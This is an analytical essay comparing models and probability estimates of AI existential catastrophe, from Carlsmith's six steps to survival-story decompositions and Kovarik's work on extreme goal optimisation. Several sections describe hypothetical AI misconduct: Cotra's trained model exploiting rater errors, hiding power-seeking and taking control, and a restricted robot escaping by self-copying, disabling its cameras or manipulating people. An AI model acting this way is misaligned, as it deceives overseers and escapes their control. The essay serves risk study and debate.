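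Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, made a related point in dialogues with Yudkowsky that appeared in 2021 and 2022. Yudkowsky presented his expectations about powerful AI as consequences of a deep theory of how any mind that achieves difficult goals must work. Ngo replied that deep scientific theories had earned their standing by making surprising predictions in advance, and asked for such predictions from Yudkowsky's theory. Yudkowsky compared himself to someone who knows thermodynamics and can be sure, without inspecting every wheel, that a design for a perpetual-motion machine won't work.

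The comparison is a good defence of ignoring the mechanism, since the physicist doesn't need to know the design. But the physicist can be so sure only because thermodynamics had already made many precise predictions about engines and chemical reactions that people then checked. No theory of minds has a record like that. In a conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky from the same period, published as a transcript, Christiano asked Yudkowsky for a more modest prediction, of how the strength of chess programs had risen over time and whether the arrival of neural networks would show up as a jump. A good answer would show that the theory implies something definite about data people can look up, though it wouldn't establish that superintelligence is dangerous.

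### A direction or a probability

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, instead describes a particular training method in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). A company trains one large network, which she calls Alex, on a wide range of computer tasks and rewards it according to human ratings. The company is racing its competitors and takes only the obvious precautions.

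In her argument, the raters sometimes reward a result that looks good over one that is good. As Alex comes to understand how its training works, it can score higher by exploiting these mistakes than by being honest. The company then sets many copies of Alex to work on research, which soon moves too fast for people to follow. At that point, taking control would get Alex more of what it wants than continuing to obey, whether it wants high ratings for their own sake or something else. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) similarly argues that if power-seeking often leads to results that people reward, punishing it when they notice may only teach the AI to seek power less openly.

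Cotra's conclusion is narrower than Yudkowsky and Soares's because it applies only to companies that train AI roughly in this way. But it gives critics much more to examine, even without a superintelligence. Researchers can check whether raters reward deception and whether models can tell that they are in training, and developers can ask what would change if the raters had better tools.

The design-independent argument is also a model, though a very abstract one. Yudkowsky calls his reasoning about the airport "a strange model", which predicts the end of a journey but none of the steps. The design-independent argument represents an AI by its ability and its goal, and humanity by its ability to resist. Readers can criticize the argument because they can see that its conclusion fails if the AI's goal includes human welfare, or if humans keep enough of an advantage. But it isn't yet an explicit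 model in the sense used here, because no probability follows from its assumptions.

The arguments do imply that, for a great many designs, an AI whose goals leave people out becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. Tarsney rightly remarks that a 50% chance of a power-seeking superintelligence would be more than enough to worry about, but his results don't establish that probability. He says that estimating it would require well-founded assumptions about how an AI's goals come about and what it would risk by seeking power. Yudkowsky and Soares's "vanishingly unlikely" is an assumption of that kind, and most of their near-certainty comes from it. They support it with an analogy with evolution, which is disputed, and with observations about current training methods, so their estimate still depends on how developers build the AI.

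## Explicit models of AI catastrophe and the numbers they give

Several people have written down the kind of assumptions Tarsney asks for, and some have assigned each one a probability, without past AI catastrophes to base the numbers on.

### A map of the routes

Nuclear engineers use fault trees to work out how a reactor could fail. They put the accident at the top and the events that could lead to it underneath, and join them with logic gates. An AND gate means that all the events below it have to happen, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, draw a tree like this for AI. At the top, a superintelligence takes control from humanity and causes a global catastrophe. That requires all of the following:

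1. An AI that keeps improving itself can become superintelligent.
2. People build an AI that is able to start this process.
3. Containment fails, and the AI gains a decisive advantage over humanity.
4. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
5. The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting on its unsafe goals.

Most of these conditions have branches of their own. For example, people might build the AI in the second condition from a new design or by copying a human brain, which would mean scanning the brain, converting the scan to digital form and running it. Under the fourth condition there are three approaches to safe goals: mathematical proof before launch, training while the AI improves itself, and anything else. Each can fail for five reasons: nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the programmers make a mistake, an adversary interferes, or something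 else happens. Each failure can occur before or during the AI's self-improvement, so this condition alone has 30 entries. The tree also shows where interventions such as review boards for risky research might help.

Barrett and Baum's model contains no probabilities. Every entry is either true or false, because Barrett and Baum thought that estimating the numbers rigorously would take far more research. Developers could build safety measures into the AI before launch or take them while it improves itself. Nobody knows whether one kind would be enough or both are necessary, so the gate is labeled "AND/OR?". Suppose each kind has a 50% chance of failing, independently of the other. The chance of overall failure is then 25% if either kind is enough and 75% if both are necessary.

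The same ambiguity appears in their account of containment by accident. They first write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail or if people can't confine the resulting superintelligence, but then restate the condition with "and" instead of "or". Anyone programming the tree would have to choose one of the two.

The tree is useful as a checklist, but it covers only AIs that improve themselves. Barrett and Baum also assume, for the sake of the analysis, that losing control to a superintelligence isn't a catastrophe unless the AI then does something terrible. Anyone who counts permanent disempowerment itself as a catastrophe would need a different top event.

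### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith's report, one of the papers that people sent to Cowen, does assign probabilities. It concerns AI systems that outperform people at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would help them. In 2021 Carlsmith estimated the chance of each step by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
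|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
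| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. A reader who shares Barrett and Baum's assumption about losing control might lower the probability of the last step to 50%, which would reduce the total to 2.7%.

In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% without publishing new figures for the steps. If he changed only one step, it must have been the third or the fifth, and it must have gone from 40% to at least 78%. Raising any other step, even to 100%, would bring the total to no more than 7.9%. He may also have made small changes to several steps. Or he may have changed his overall impression and left the steps alone, in which case the new figure no longer comes from the model.

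### How 18.7% became 1.6%

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest in 2022, uses nearly the same steps and arrives at 1.6%. Its author, who has a background in health economics, surveyed 42 people interested in the subject, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions assumed that somebody invents AGI and set no deadline. These were the averaged answers:

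| Step | Everyone | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AGI is much harder to build than misaligned AGI that looks attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives it a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| It meets situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
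| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% |

The author objected that one average per step hides how much the respondents disagree. A computer therefore picked one person's answer to each question at random, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Slightly more than half of the products were below 3%, while about 5% of them were 50% or higher. Low products are common because one low answer is enough to produce them, and high answers can't make up for it. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% make about 1.3%, and a further step at 100% leaves the product where it was. The 1.6% is a geometric mean of the 5,000 results. (Strictly, the author averaged the odds in this way and converted the answer back into a probability.)

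A smaller example shows how much depends on the kind of average. Suppose catastrophe takes two steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their arithmetic mean is

(0.01 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.81)/4 = 0.25,

and their geometric mean is

(0.01 × 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.81)^(1/4) = 0.09.

Averaging the odds geometrically, as the essay does, gives about 12.5%. The essay is right that the risk is probably low in a case like this, because three of the four products are below 10%. But if the process were repeated a thousand times, catastrophe would happen about 250 times, mostly when the risk was 81%. Anyone betting on the outcome should therefore use 25%.

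That is also the answer one gets by averaging each step to 50% and multiplying. The two methods always agree if the steps vary independently, so being unsure about the inputs doesn't by itself lower the overall risk. The essay's low figure comes mainly from its choice of average. One reader gave the arithmetic mean of the 5,000 products as 9.65%, and the essay's own conclusion mentions a simple average of perhaps 15%. The 1.6% can't be the overall probability in any case. If 5% of the simulated worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least

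0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025,

or 2.5%.

The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we see no aliens. If a coin toss decided whether there are ten billion alien civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but nobody should be surprised to see none. The average is misleading because the question is whether there are any aliens. If a coin toss decided whether the risk of extinction is 3% or 33%, however, the risk before the toss would be the average, 18%.

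Defenders of the essay replied that a geometric mean of odds is a reasonable way to combine different people's forecasts of the same event. It may be, but the author seems to have already combined the answers to each question this way, and those averages multiply to 18.7%.

The simulation also mixes answers from different people. Someone who thinks AGI will be easy to align may well think it will be easy to contain too. In the two-step example, if the steps are always both low or both high, the only products are 1% and 81%, and the arithmetic mean rises from 25% to 41%. The author admits the method is "incredibly brittle" when the steps are related like this.

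The third step excludes cases where somebody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task, because the contest asked only about AI that gets out of control. These cases therefore count as "low-risk" for loss of control, even if everyone dies. Based on the averaged answers, their probability is 0.972 × 0.728 × 0.375, or about 27%.

The paper's best argument is that research showing whether the risk from AI is high or low could be very useful, because people would want to respond very differently in the two cases. This argument doesn't depend on any average. Suppose a builder tells you that your house has a 50% chance of catching fire each year if Smith did the wiring, and a 1% chance if someone else did. It would be silly to prepare for a risk somewhere in between when you could find out who did the wiring.

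### Do long chains make the risk look small?

Yudkowsky calls one common mistake in this kind of estimate the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver described six stages Trump had to survive, suggested a 50% chance at each, and got about 2%, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance of surviving the fifth should be higher than it seemed beforehand. People who break an outcome into steps often forget to adjust for this. Some also stay near 50% at every step because anything higher feels overconfident.

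The survey behind the 1.6% also asked people directly for the chance that AGI gets out of control and causes a catastrophe, which allows a rough test of how breaking the question into steps affects the estimate. The direct answers averaged 23.2%, compared with 18.7% for the product of the steps. For the experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Breaking the question into steps lowered the estimate by about a fifth to a quarter. The same people answered both versions and may have tried to be consistent, so the difference might otherwise have been larger. Some of it could also come from averaging each step separately. The difference is far smaller than the gap between LeCun's and Yampolskiy's estimates.

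A chain's estimate can also be too low because the chain describes only one route to catastrophe. If Carlsmith's route has a 5% chance and an unrelated route, such as terrorists using AI to make a virus, has a 3% chance, the total is about 8%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore includes a conceptual model that treats catastrophic risk route by route. Adding up routes is complicated, though, because several may depend on the same event. For instance, if nobody builds superintelligence, every route that requires it is ruled out.

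### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues approach the problem from the other end in *AI Survival Stories* (2025). They ask how humanity could survive and find four main ways:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
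- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Writing T, C, A and O for the success of each, and "not" for its failure, the probability is

P(doom) = P(not T) × P(not C | not T) × P(not A | not T, not C) × P(not O | not T, not C, not A),

where everything after a vertical line has already happened. If each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the result is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. Cappelen and colleagues try several other sets of numbers:

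| Outlook | Chance that each safeguard works, in order | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their chances of failure at each safeguard differ by a factor of only nine. This partly explains how people who know the same facts can give such different estimates. If all four safeguards are equally likely to work, agreeing with LeCun's figure of less than 0.01% means giving each a chance of about 90% or more, while agreeing with Yampolskiy's 99.99% means giving each a chance of about 1 in 40,000. In a model with four chances of survival, near-certain doom therefore requires much more confidence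 than near-certain safety. People who reject Yampolskiy's figure for that reason are assuming that all four chances are real.

Cappelen and colleagues think the risk is at least 5%. If the two plateaus have a combined 80% chance of succeeding, the total risk is below 5% only if alignment or oversight would save humanity more than 75% of the time when the plateaus fail. Cappelen and colleagues consider this a strong claim, but alignment and oversight reach 75% together if each has a 50% chance of working, which is what their moderate optimist believes. The calculation shows what someone with a lower estimate has to accept, but it doesn't show that accepting it would be unreasonable.

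Their figures aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's. They cover the next few thousand years, while his stop at 2070, and their definition of doom includes a drastic fall in the human population and a loss of the ability to make meaningful choices. The same person could therefore reasonably give a much higher probability in their model than in his.

### What the list leaves out

Both models multiply conditional probabilities, but scenarios left out of Carlsmith's chain count as safe, while those left out of the list of survival stories count as doom. The philosopher Leonard Dung draws this contrast in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* and concludes that chains like Carlsmith's give a lower bound on the risk and survival stories give an upper bound. He recommends using them together. If the lower bound were above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates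 would have to be wrong.

His example of a missing story is a world with many superintelligent AIs. Some or all of them might have goals that conflict with ours, but no single one could take over because the others would stop it. Individual humans are in a similar position now, since nobody is powerful enough to kill everyone else and it is hard to organise a large group that wants to. Cappelen and colleagues had treated such worlds as a form of oversight. In their reply to critics, they agree to add them as a fifth story and sketch how having many AIs might help. If half of all superintelligences turn out to be aligned, humanity has an even chance of surviving in a world with only one. In a world with many that bargain with each other, the aligned half could end up with about half the resources, plenty for humans to live on. They add that the AIs might fight instead of bargaining, that the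 misaligned ones might find it easy to kill us anyway, and that alignment might make an AI weaker.

The bounds hold only if the probabilities inside each model are right, and they are useful only if both models cover the same outcome and the same period. Carlsmith's 5% is one person's estimate for the period to 2070, and the moderate optimist's 6.25% is an illustration covering thousands of years, so together they don't show that the risk lies between 5% and 6.25%.

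Grossi (2025) shows in *What are the odds?* that adding "some other way to survive" to the list does little to complete it. If the extra entry is given a 50% chance of working, the 6.25% risk falls to 3.125%. But if the entry contains four separate ways to survive, each with a 50% chance, the risk falls to 0.5⁸, or 0.39%. Nobody can say how many unknown ways to survive there are, so he thinks there is no sensible basis for putting a number on the entry or on P(doom). Dung similarly argues that people can't estimate the chance of a collection of scenarios when they have no idea what is in it.

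Cappelen and colleagues accept in principle that their method gives an upper bound, but doubt that it is far too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to your party. You consider illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, and it would be odd if something else kept him away, though it could. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to cut the risk by a factor of 16 by assuming four safeguards that nobody can name. However, you know the usual reasons for missing a party because you have seen many people do it. Nobody has seen a species survive superintelligence, so it would be less surprising if the list of ways to survive omitted an important one.

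### Safeguards that fail together

Grossi's other main objection is that the safeguards overlap. If AI becomes extremely powerful, people will probably use AI to watch over it, and that works only if they can trust the AI that does the watching. So when alignment fails, some methods of oversight fail with it. Grossi divides oversight into methods that rely on aligned AI and methods that don't, and gives each kind half of the original 50%. Once alignment has failed, only the second half is left, and oversight has a 75% chance of failing. The total becomes

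0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.09375,

or about 9.4%. (He calls this an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50%.) He then adds a third kind of oversight that relies on a successful ban, which raises the total to 10.4%.

As Grossi acknowledges, his objection does not change the formula. The model already uses the probability that oversight fails given that alignment has failed, so a careful person would have considered the overlap before estimating it. The objection applies to people who enter 50% at every step because they have no better estimate. It also relies on dividing oversight into equally likely kinds, and a different division would give a different total. A failure of alignment need not disable every oversight method that uses AI. Researchers are trying to use weaker, trusted AIs to supervise stronger, untrusted ones, and such methods could still work even if the strongest systems were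 misaligned.

Grossi has a better example of how one safeguard can damage another. Suppose an accident frightens governments into banning AI research, funding for safety work ends along with the rest, and an AI that improves itself becomes extremely powerful anyway. The methods of oversight would then be out of date. Grossi thinks something like this happened with nuclear power, where accidents discouraged research that might have produced safer reactors. The model has only one entry for the failure of a ban, whether governments never tried one or tried and gave up. Suppose oversight fails 50% of the time if nobody tried a ban and 80% of the time if a ban collapsed, and the two cases are equally likely. Oversight then fails 65% of the time overall, and the total rises from 6.25% to 8.1%.

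Cappelen and colleagues also describe an opposite case, in which better oversight makes a ban less likely. In 2030 a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a more powerful AI gets past the safety system and destroys humanity. This is no reason to let the first disaster happen, and Cappelen and colleagues say that nothing in their argument supports causing accidents. But multiplying four fixed numbers can't show what happens when work on one safeguard changes the others. To show that, a model has to include what people do and let the later probabilities depend on it.

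### An economy with one violent trader

One blogger answered Cowen with a model in his own discipline's style. It starts from a textbook economy in which people own goods and trade them at market prices. The first trader is a superintelligent AI, and before trading starts it can kill everybody else and take what they own. Let k be 1 if it does this and 0 if it doesn't, p_j the price of good j, e_ij the amount of good j that trader i owns at the start, and x_1j the amount the AI ends up with. The AI has to satisfy

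Σ_j p_j x_1j = (1 − k) Σ_j p_j e_1j + k Σ_i Σ_j p_j e_ij.

The right-hand side is the value of the AI's own goods if it trades, and the value of everyone's goods if it kills. The blogger proves that there is always an equilibrium in which the AI kills everybody, and that no other equilibrium is better for the AI.

The proof is correct, but the result is not surprising, because the AI gives up nothing by attacking and always wins. The author concedes that adding the option to seize everything feels almost like cheating. A reader pointed out that the economy has no production, so the AI loses nothing by killing people whose future work it might have wanted. The result also changes a lot if the attack can fail. Suppose the AI cares only about its share of the world's resources, expects 60% if it trades, and gets nothing if it attacks and loses. It should then attack only if its chance of winning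 is above 60%.

The model has equations, unlike Carlsmith's, but no probability of extinction follows from it. Its author hopes it will make sceptics say which assumption they reject. They might think that AIs won't be able to kill everyone, that developers will give them goals that rule it out, or that AIs won't pursue goals as single-mindedly as traders in economic models do. Each of these is a more useful reply than "there is no model", although a sceptic could have made any of them to the same argument written without equations.

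### Locating a disagreement

In 2023 the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) turned Carlsmith's steps into software that anyone could use in a web browser. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes the program, which multiplies six probabilities that users set with sliders. One example in the paper comes to 0.37%, described there as a result that many AI safety specialists would find extremely optimistic. Users can also load the estimates of people whom Open Philanthropy had asked to review Carlsmith's report. The median of the reviewers' totals is 9.15%, but the totals vary widely. In the curve the program fits to them, about 10% of the distribution lies above a risk of 17% and about 5% above 27%. A few reviewers have no total because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's steps at all.

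The program also lets users include reasons that don't fit into the steps, such as the comparison with a more intelligent species taking over. Users decide how strongly these reasons suggest a catastrophe and how much weight they deserve, and the program doesn't determine what the weight should be. If the steps give 5%, the comparison gives 25%, and the steps count three times as much, an ordinary weighted average is (3 × 5% + 25%)/4, or 10%.

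The most general objection to these models is that every input is still somebody's judgement. If people can't estimate the chance of extinction, it isn't obvious why they would be better at estimating the chance that an AI's search for power "scales". But there is sometimes better evidence on narrower questions. Engineers can measure how fast AI is improving, and researchers can test whether training makes models deceptive, while no experiment bears directly on all six steps at once. This advantage is greatest for the early steps and smallest for the last two, because the evidence about those would arrive during the catastrophe.

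MTAIR expresses the hope that models will help people cooperate, and cites a dispute about the huge oil platforms off Santa Barbara. For decades, oil companies, environmental groups, fishermen and government agencies couldn't agree on what to do with them. After analysts built a model that let them discuss specific assumptions and goals, 20 of the 22 organisations supported the same plan, and California made it law. The example is encouraging, but those organisations were choosing between a few options for objects that anyone could inspect, and they could support the same plan for different reasons. People who argue about P(doom) have nothing comparable to inspect, and many of them disagree about whether there is a problem.

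More modestly, a model can show where people disagree. In the survey behind the 1.6%, the experts gave a total of 29.6% and the whole group gave 18.7%. A little over half of this gap comes from one step, whether an AI that has begun to do damage would go on to disempower humanity. The experts put this at 75.9% and the group at 57.0%, and replacing the group's answer with the experts' raises the group's total to 24.9%. The author attributes almost all of the gap to this step, which is too much, but it does matter much more than any other. The two groups gave nearly the same answers about incentives and about the difficulty of alignment, so arguing about those would do little to resolve their disagreement.

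Models can also reveal a disagreement between people whose totals are the same. The moderate optimist gives each of the four safeguards a 50% chance of working and arrives at 6.25%. Another person might report the same P(doom) because they think there is only a 6.25% chance that anybody ever builds extremely powerful AI, but that it would certainly kill everyone. If it became clear that no scientific barrier or ban would stop such an AI from being built, the first person's estimate would rise to 25% and the second person's to 100%.

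## Whether any model could be good enough

In nearly all of these models, people supply the probabilities and the model only combines them. A more ambitious model would contain an AI, a goal and a world to act in, and would show whether extinction follows. In *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson ask what such a model would have to include to be informative. Their answer leads them to suspect that the danger could be real but undetectable by current scientific methods.

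### The rocket and the Moon

They explain their method with an imaginary argument. Alice has built a rocket and is sure it will land on the Moon. Bob thinks it will miss because it is pointing directly at the Moon, which will move before the rocket arrives. Alice and Bob agree to settle this with a model, but an accurate one might need differential calculus, which neither of them understands and which may not have been invented yet in their world.

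Alice and Bob can still look for a model that is inaccurate but good enough to test Bob's argument. It has to represent the directions of the rocket and the Moon, let the Moon move, and allow them to work out how long the rocket takes to reach the Moon's original position. A model with a stationary Moon is useless for this, however accurate its other details. But a model that meets all three requirements could still leave out the Moon's diameter, and then they couldn't tell a hit from a near miss. The model must also be an attempt to describe reality, so Bob can't make up a speed for the Moon and conclude that the rocket will miss.

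### Almost any goal, pursued to the extreme

Kovarik and colleagues apply this method to the hypothesis that almost any goal people specify for an AI would lead to human extinction if the AI pursued it to the extreme. They call it the weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, after the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They examine one argument for it, without claiming that it is the best:

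1. People can't specify their values perfectly, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of physics.
2. An imperfect goal gives the AI reason to disrupt its environment, because it can take almost anything apart for resources (a form of instrumental convergence).
3. Extreme disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment.
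4. Restrictions won't hold a sufficiently powerful AI, because the world offers too many ways around them.

They illustrate the last step with a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot could promise to put a human in charge of the Earth in return for help, copy its program to a nearby computer over WiFi, or damage its own cameras so that it no longer sees the chalk. It could also find a way of manipulating people that its designers had never imagined.

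Each step adds something that a useful model has to contain:

| Step | What the model needs | Something that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Values are hard to specify | Human concerns that arise from simpler parts and don't come ready-labelled | A world where the AI's two actions are "help" and "harm" |
| The AI disrupts its environment | Objects that the AI can alter or dismantle | Gather Town, a virtual conference venue made of inert parts |
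| Disruption kills everyone | Outcomes that represent human extinction | Coast Runners, a boat-racing game where at worst the captain dies |
| Restrictions fail | At least one way around them: other agents that respond flexibly, self-copying, restrictions that are part of the world, or surprises for the designer | A model of the Earth built in the game Minecraft |

The small worlds in which researchers prove theorems about AI tend to do badly on the four conditions. One such world, in which an agent chooses between shutdown and a room that leads to three other states, fails all of them. The rewards belong directly to the states, so nothing in this world is hard to specify. The states have no parts for the agent to dismantle. No people live there, and if a researcher labeled one state "human extinction", the danger would come entirely from the label. There are no other agents, and the agent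 can't copy itself. The designer knows everything that can happen, and the limits on the agent's moves lie outside the world, where the agent can't tamper with them.

It is still useful for studying whether random goals favor keeping options open, which is part of the second step, but it is not enough to test the whole argument. The textbook economy with a superintelligent trader is only slightly better for that purpose. It includes an outcome in which everyone else dies, but the AI causes it by choosing an action that the modeller has already defined as killing everyone else.

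### Too complex to solve, too dangerous to try

A modeller could meet the conditions by adding detail to the modelled world, such as people made of cells, buildings that an AI can melt down and governments that fight back, but every addition makes the model harder to analyse. For a rigorous result, Kovarik and colleagues want an outstanding team of experts to be able to find a near-optimal strategy for each goal and prove it is near-optimal. Some card games meet this standard, but computer scientists solved one two-player form of poker only in 2015, and poker has no moves that change the physical world. The real world meets every condition except solvability, and so would a perfect simulation of it.

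Kovarik and colleagues say it seems possible that every informative model is too complex to solve, but they don't prove it. In *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart*, which introduces his posts on the subject, Kovarik conjectures that the hypothesis is false in any world simple enough for formal analysis, even if it is true in ours. If he is right, researchers would fail to prove that AI is dangerous whether or not it is, so their failure would not be evidence of safety. He hopes this will help advocates answer people who are sceptical because nobody has rigorously described the threat. The argument does answer that objection, but it isn't evidence of danger either.

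Solvability is also a demanding standard. Climate scientists can't solve their equations exactly, so they run them on computers and compare the results with the weather. Kovarik and colleagues accept that a world that fails only the solvability condition could still be useful for experiments. But to learn what an extremely capable AI would do there, researchers would need to put one in it, which would itself be dangerous if the fear of such an AI is justified.

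Experiments on weaker systems are safer but harder to interpret. In an appendix to *Without specific countermeasures*, Cotra imagines aliens who learn that a human spaceship will land on their planet in ten years and experiment on mice to find out whether humans will conquer them. They would probably do better to rely on what they already believed. She calls the example deliberately extreme and thinks experiments on small AI models are considerably more promising. That seems right, since small and large models come from similar training, but someone still has to decide how far results from small models apply to large ones.

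Researchers could also divide the question into parts, as Kovarik and colleagues suggest, and study each with a manageable model. One team might test whether training gives an AI the intended goals, and another whether an AI can get around a particular restriction. To get P(doom), they would need to combine the results in a decomposition like Carlsmith's and judge how the parts interact.

*Extinction Risks from AI* takes no position on whether the hypothesis is true, and it covers only AI agents whose goals differ from what their designers intended. Deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist using AI to make a virus, would need a separate analysis. On the paper's forum page, one commenter called literal extinction an odd outcome to study, because it depends on such things as whether aliens would trade resources for copies of human minds. Kovarik replied that the ideas don't depend much on the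 choice of outcome.

The hypothesis's most important limit is that it assumes unlimited optimisation. *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law*, a companion post, contrasts this weak version with the stronger claim that there is a single level of optimisation beyond which almost any goal is fatal. Suppose all possible goals were numbered, and goal number n became fatal only at optimisation level n. The weak version would be true, because every goal would be fatal at some level. But if no AI ever got past level 10, nearly all goals would be harmless in practice. Someone can therefore accept the weak version and still put P(doom) close to zero.

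*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can know in advance the point at which optimising a flawed goal becomes harmful, and concludes that developers should limit how far they optimise general-purpose AI. Anyone who uses the hypothesis to estimate the probability of extinction by 2100 has to guess where that point is and whether AI will reach it by then.

### The chance that the model is wrong

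Suppose somebody overcomes these difficulties and builds a model that gives a probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this still isn't the probability of the catastrophe. It is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument behind the model is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

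Take a model that gives one in a million and has a 1% chance of being wrong. The formula also needs the chance of catastrophe if the model is wrong, which the model can't provide. If we guess 10%, the total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001,

or about one in 1,000. That is a thousand times the model's figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. Refining the model until it gives one in a billion would hardly change the total, but halving the chance that it is wrong would halve the total. The 10% is only a guess, but the second term is the larger one for any guess above about one in 10,000.

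A 1% chance of a serious flaw isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, though most were rounding or copying mistakes.

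They distinguish three places where an argument can fail: the background theory, the model that applies it to the case, and the calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, because the physics of his day did not include radioactivity. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. If T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation, the chance that all three hold is

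P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

For example, chances of 70%, 80% and 99% multiply to about 55%. The arithmetic in a model of AI may well be correct, but the theory behind it is much less secure than Newton's laws are for predicting an asteroid's path.

One objection is that uncertainty about an argument could just as easily make a catastrophe less likely. Ord and colleagues reply that if the model's figure is already close to zero, nearly any alternative is higher. They also apply this reasoning to their own argument. In their example, a report puts a risk at one in a billion and they raise it to one in a million. Someone who is 90% sure they are wrong to raise it should still estimate about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

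### Igniting the atmosphere

*Where's the foom?* names the atomic bomb and particle colliders as the best precedents for assessing the risk from AI. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the fear that the heat of an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Air is mostly nitrogen, so if the fusion released enough energy, the reaction could spread around the world.

Before the first test, in July 1945, he and his colleagues convinced themselves that this wouldn't happen. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, three scientists from the bomb project summarised the calculations in a 1946 report. The reaction can spread only if hot air gains more energy from fusion than it loses as radiation, and they found that the losses were always greater. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so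 one calculation used a deliberately high value, based on the size of the nuclei.

Cautious assumptions like this protect against a wrong number, but not against a process the model leaves out. The report acknowledged a distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way, and it called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

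Experts in a mature science can leave something important out of their calculations, even when they understand the underlying theory and have every reason to be careful. The designers of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb the United States tested in 1954, expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the contribution of lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman.

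But a flaw in the ignition argument would not have meant that the atmosphere would burn. In 1979, two physicists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that a runaway reaction could spread through the oceans only if seawater contained about 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and someone set off a bomb of 20 million megatons. The wartime argument may have had a considerable chance of containing a mistake, but catastrophe was very unlikely even if it did.

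### Colliders

Colliders smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Some people feared that they might create strangelets, lumps of a hypothetical kind of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. The standard reply is that cosmic rays have caused similar and often more violent collisions for billions of years, yet the Moon and the stars are still there. Physicists used a version of this argument to put the risk from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, in New York State, below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in the calculation. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one would be

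1 − 0.9999³⁰ ≈ 0.003,

or 0.3%, about 1.5 million times the stated risk.

The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the case for its safety. Even if such collisions destroyed most planets, everybody still alive would be on one that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year, and as far as anyone can tell, the flaw had not hidden a danger.

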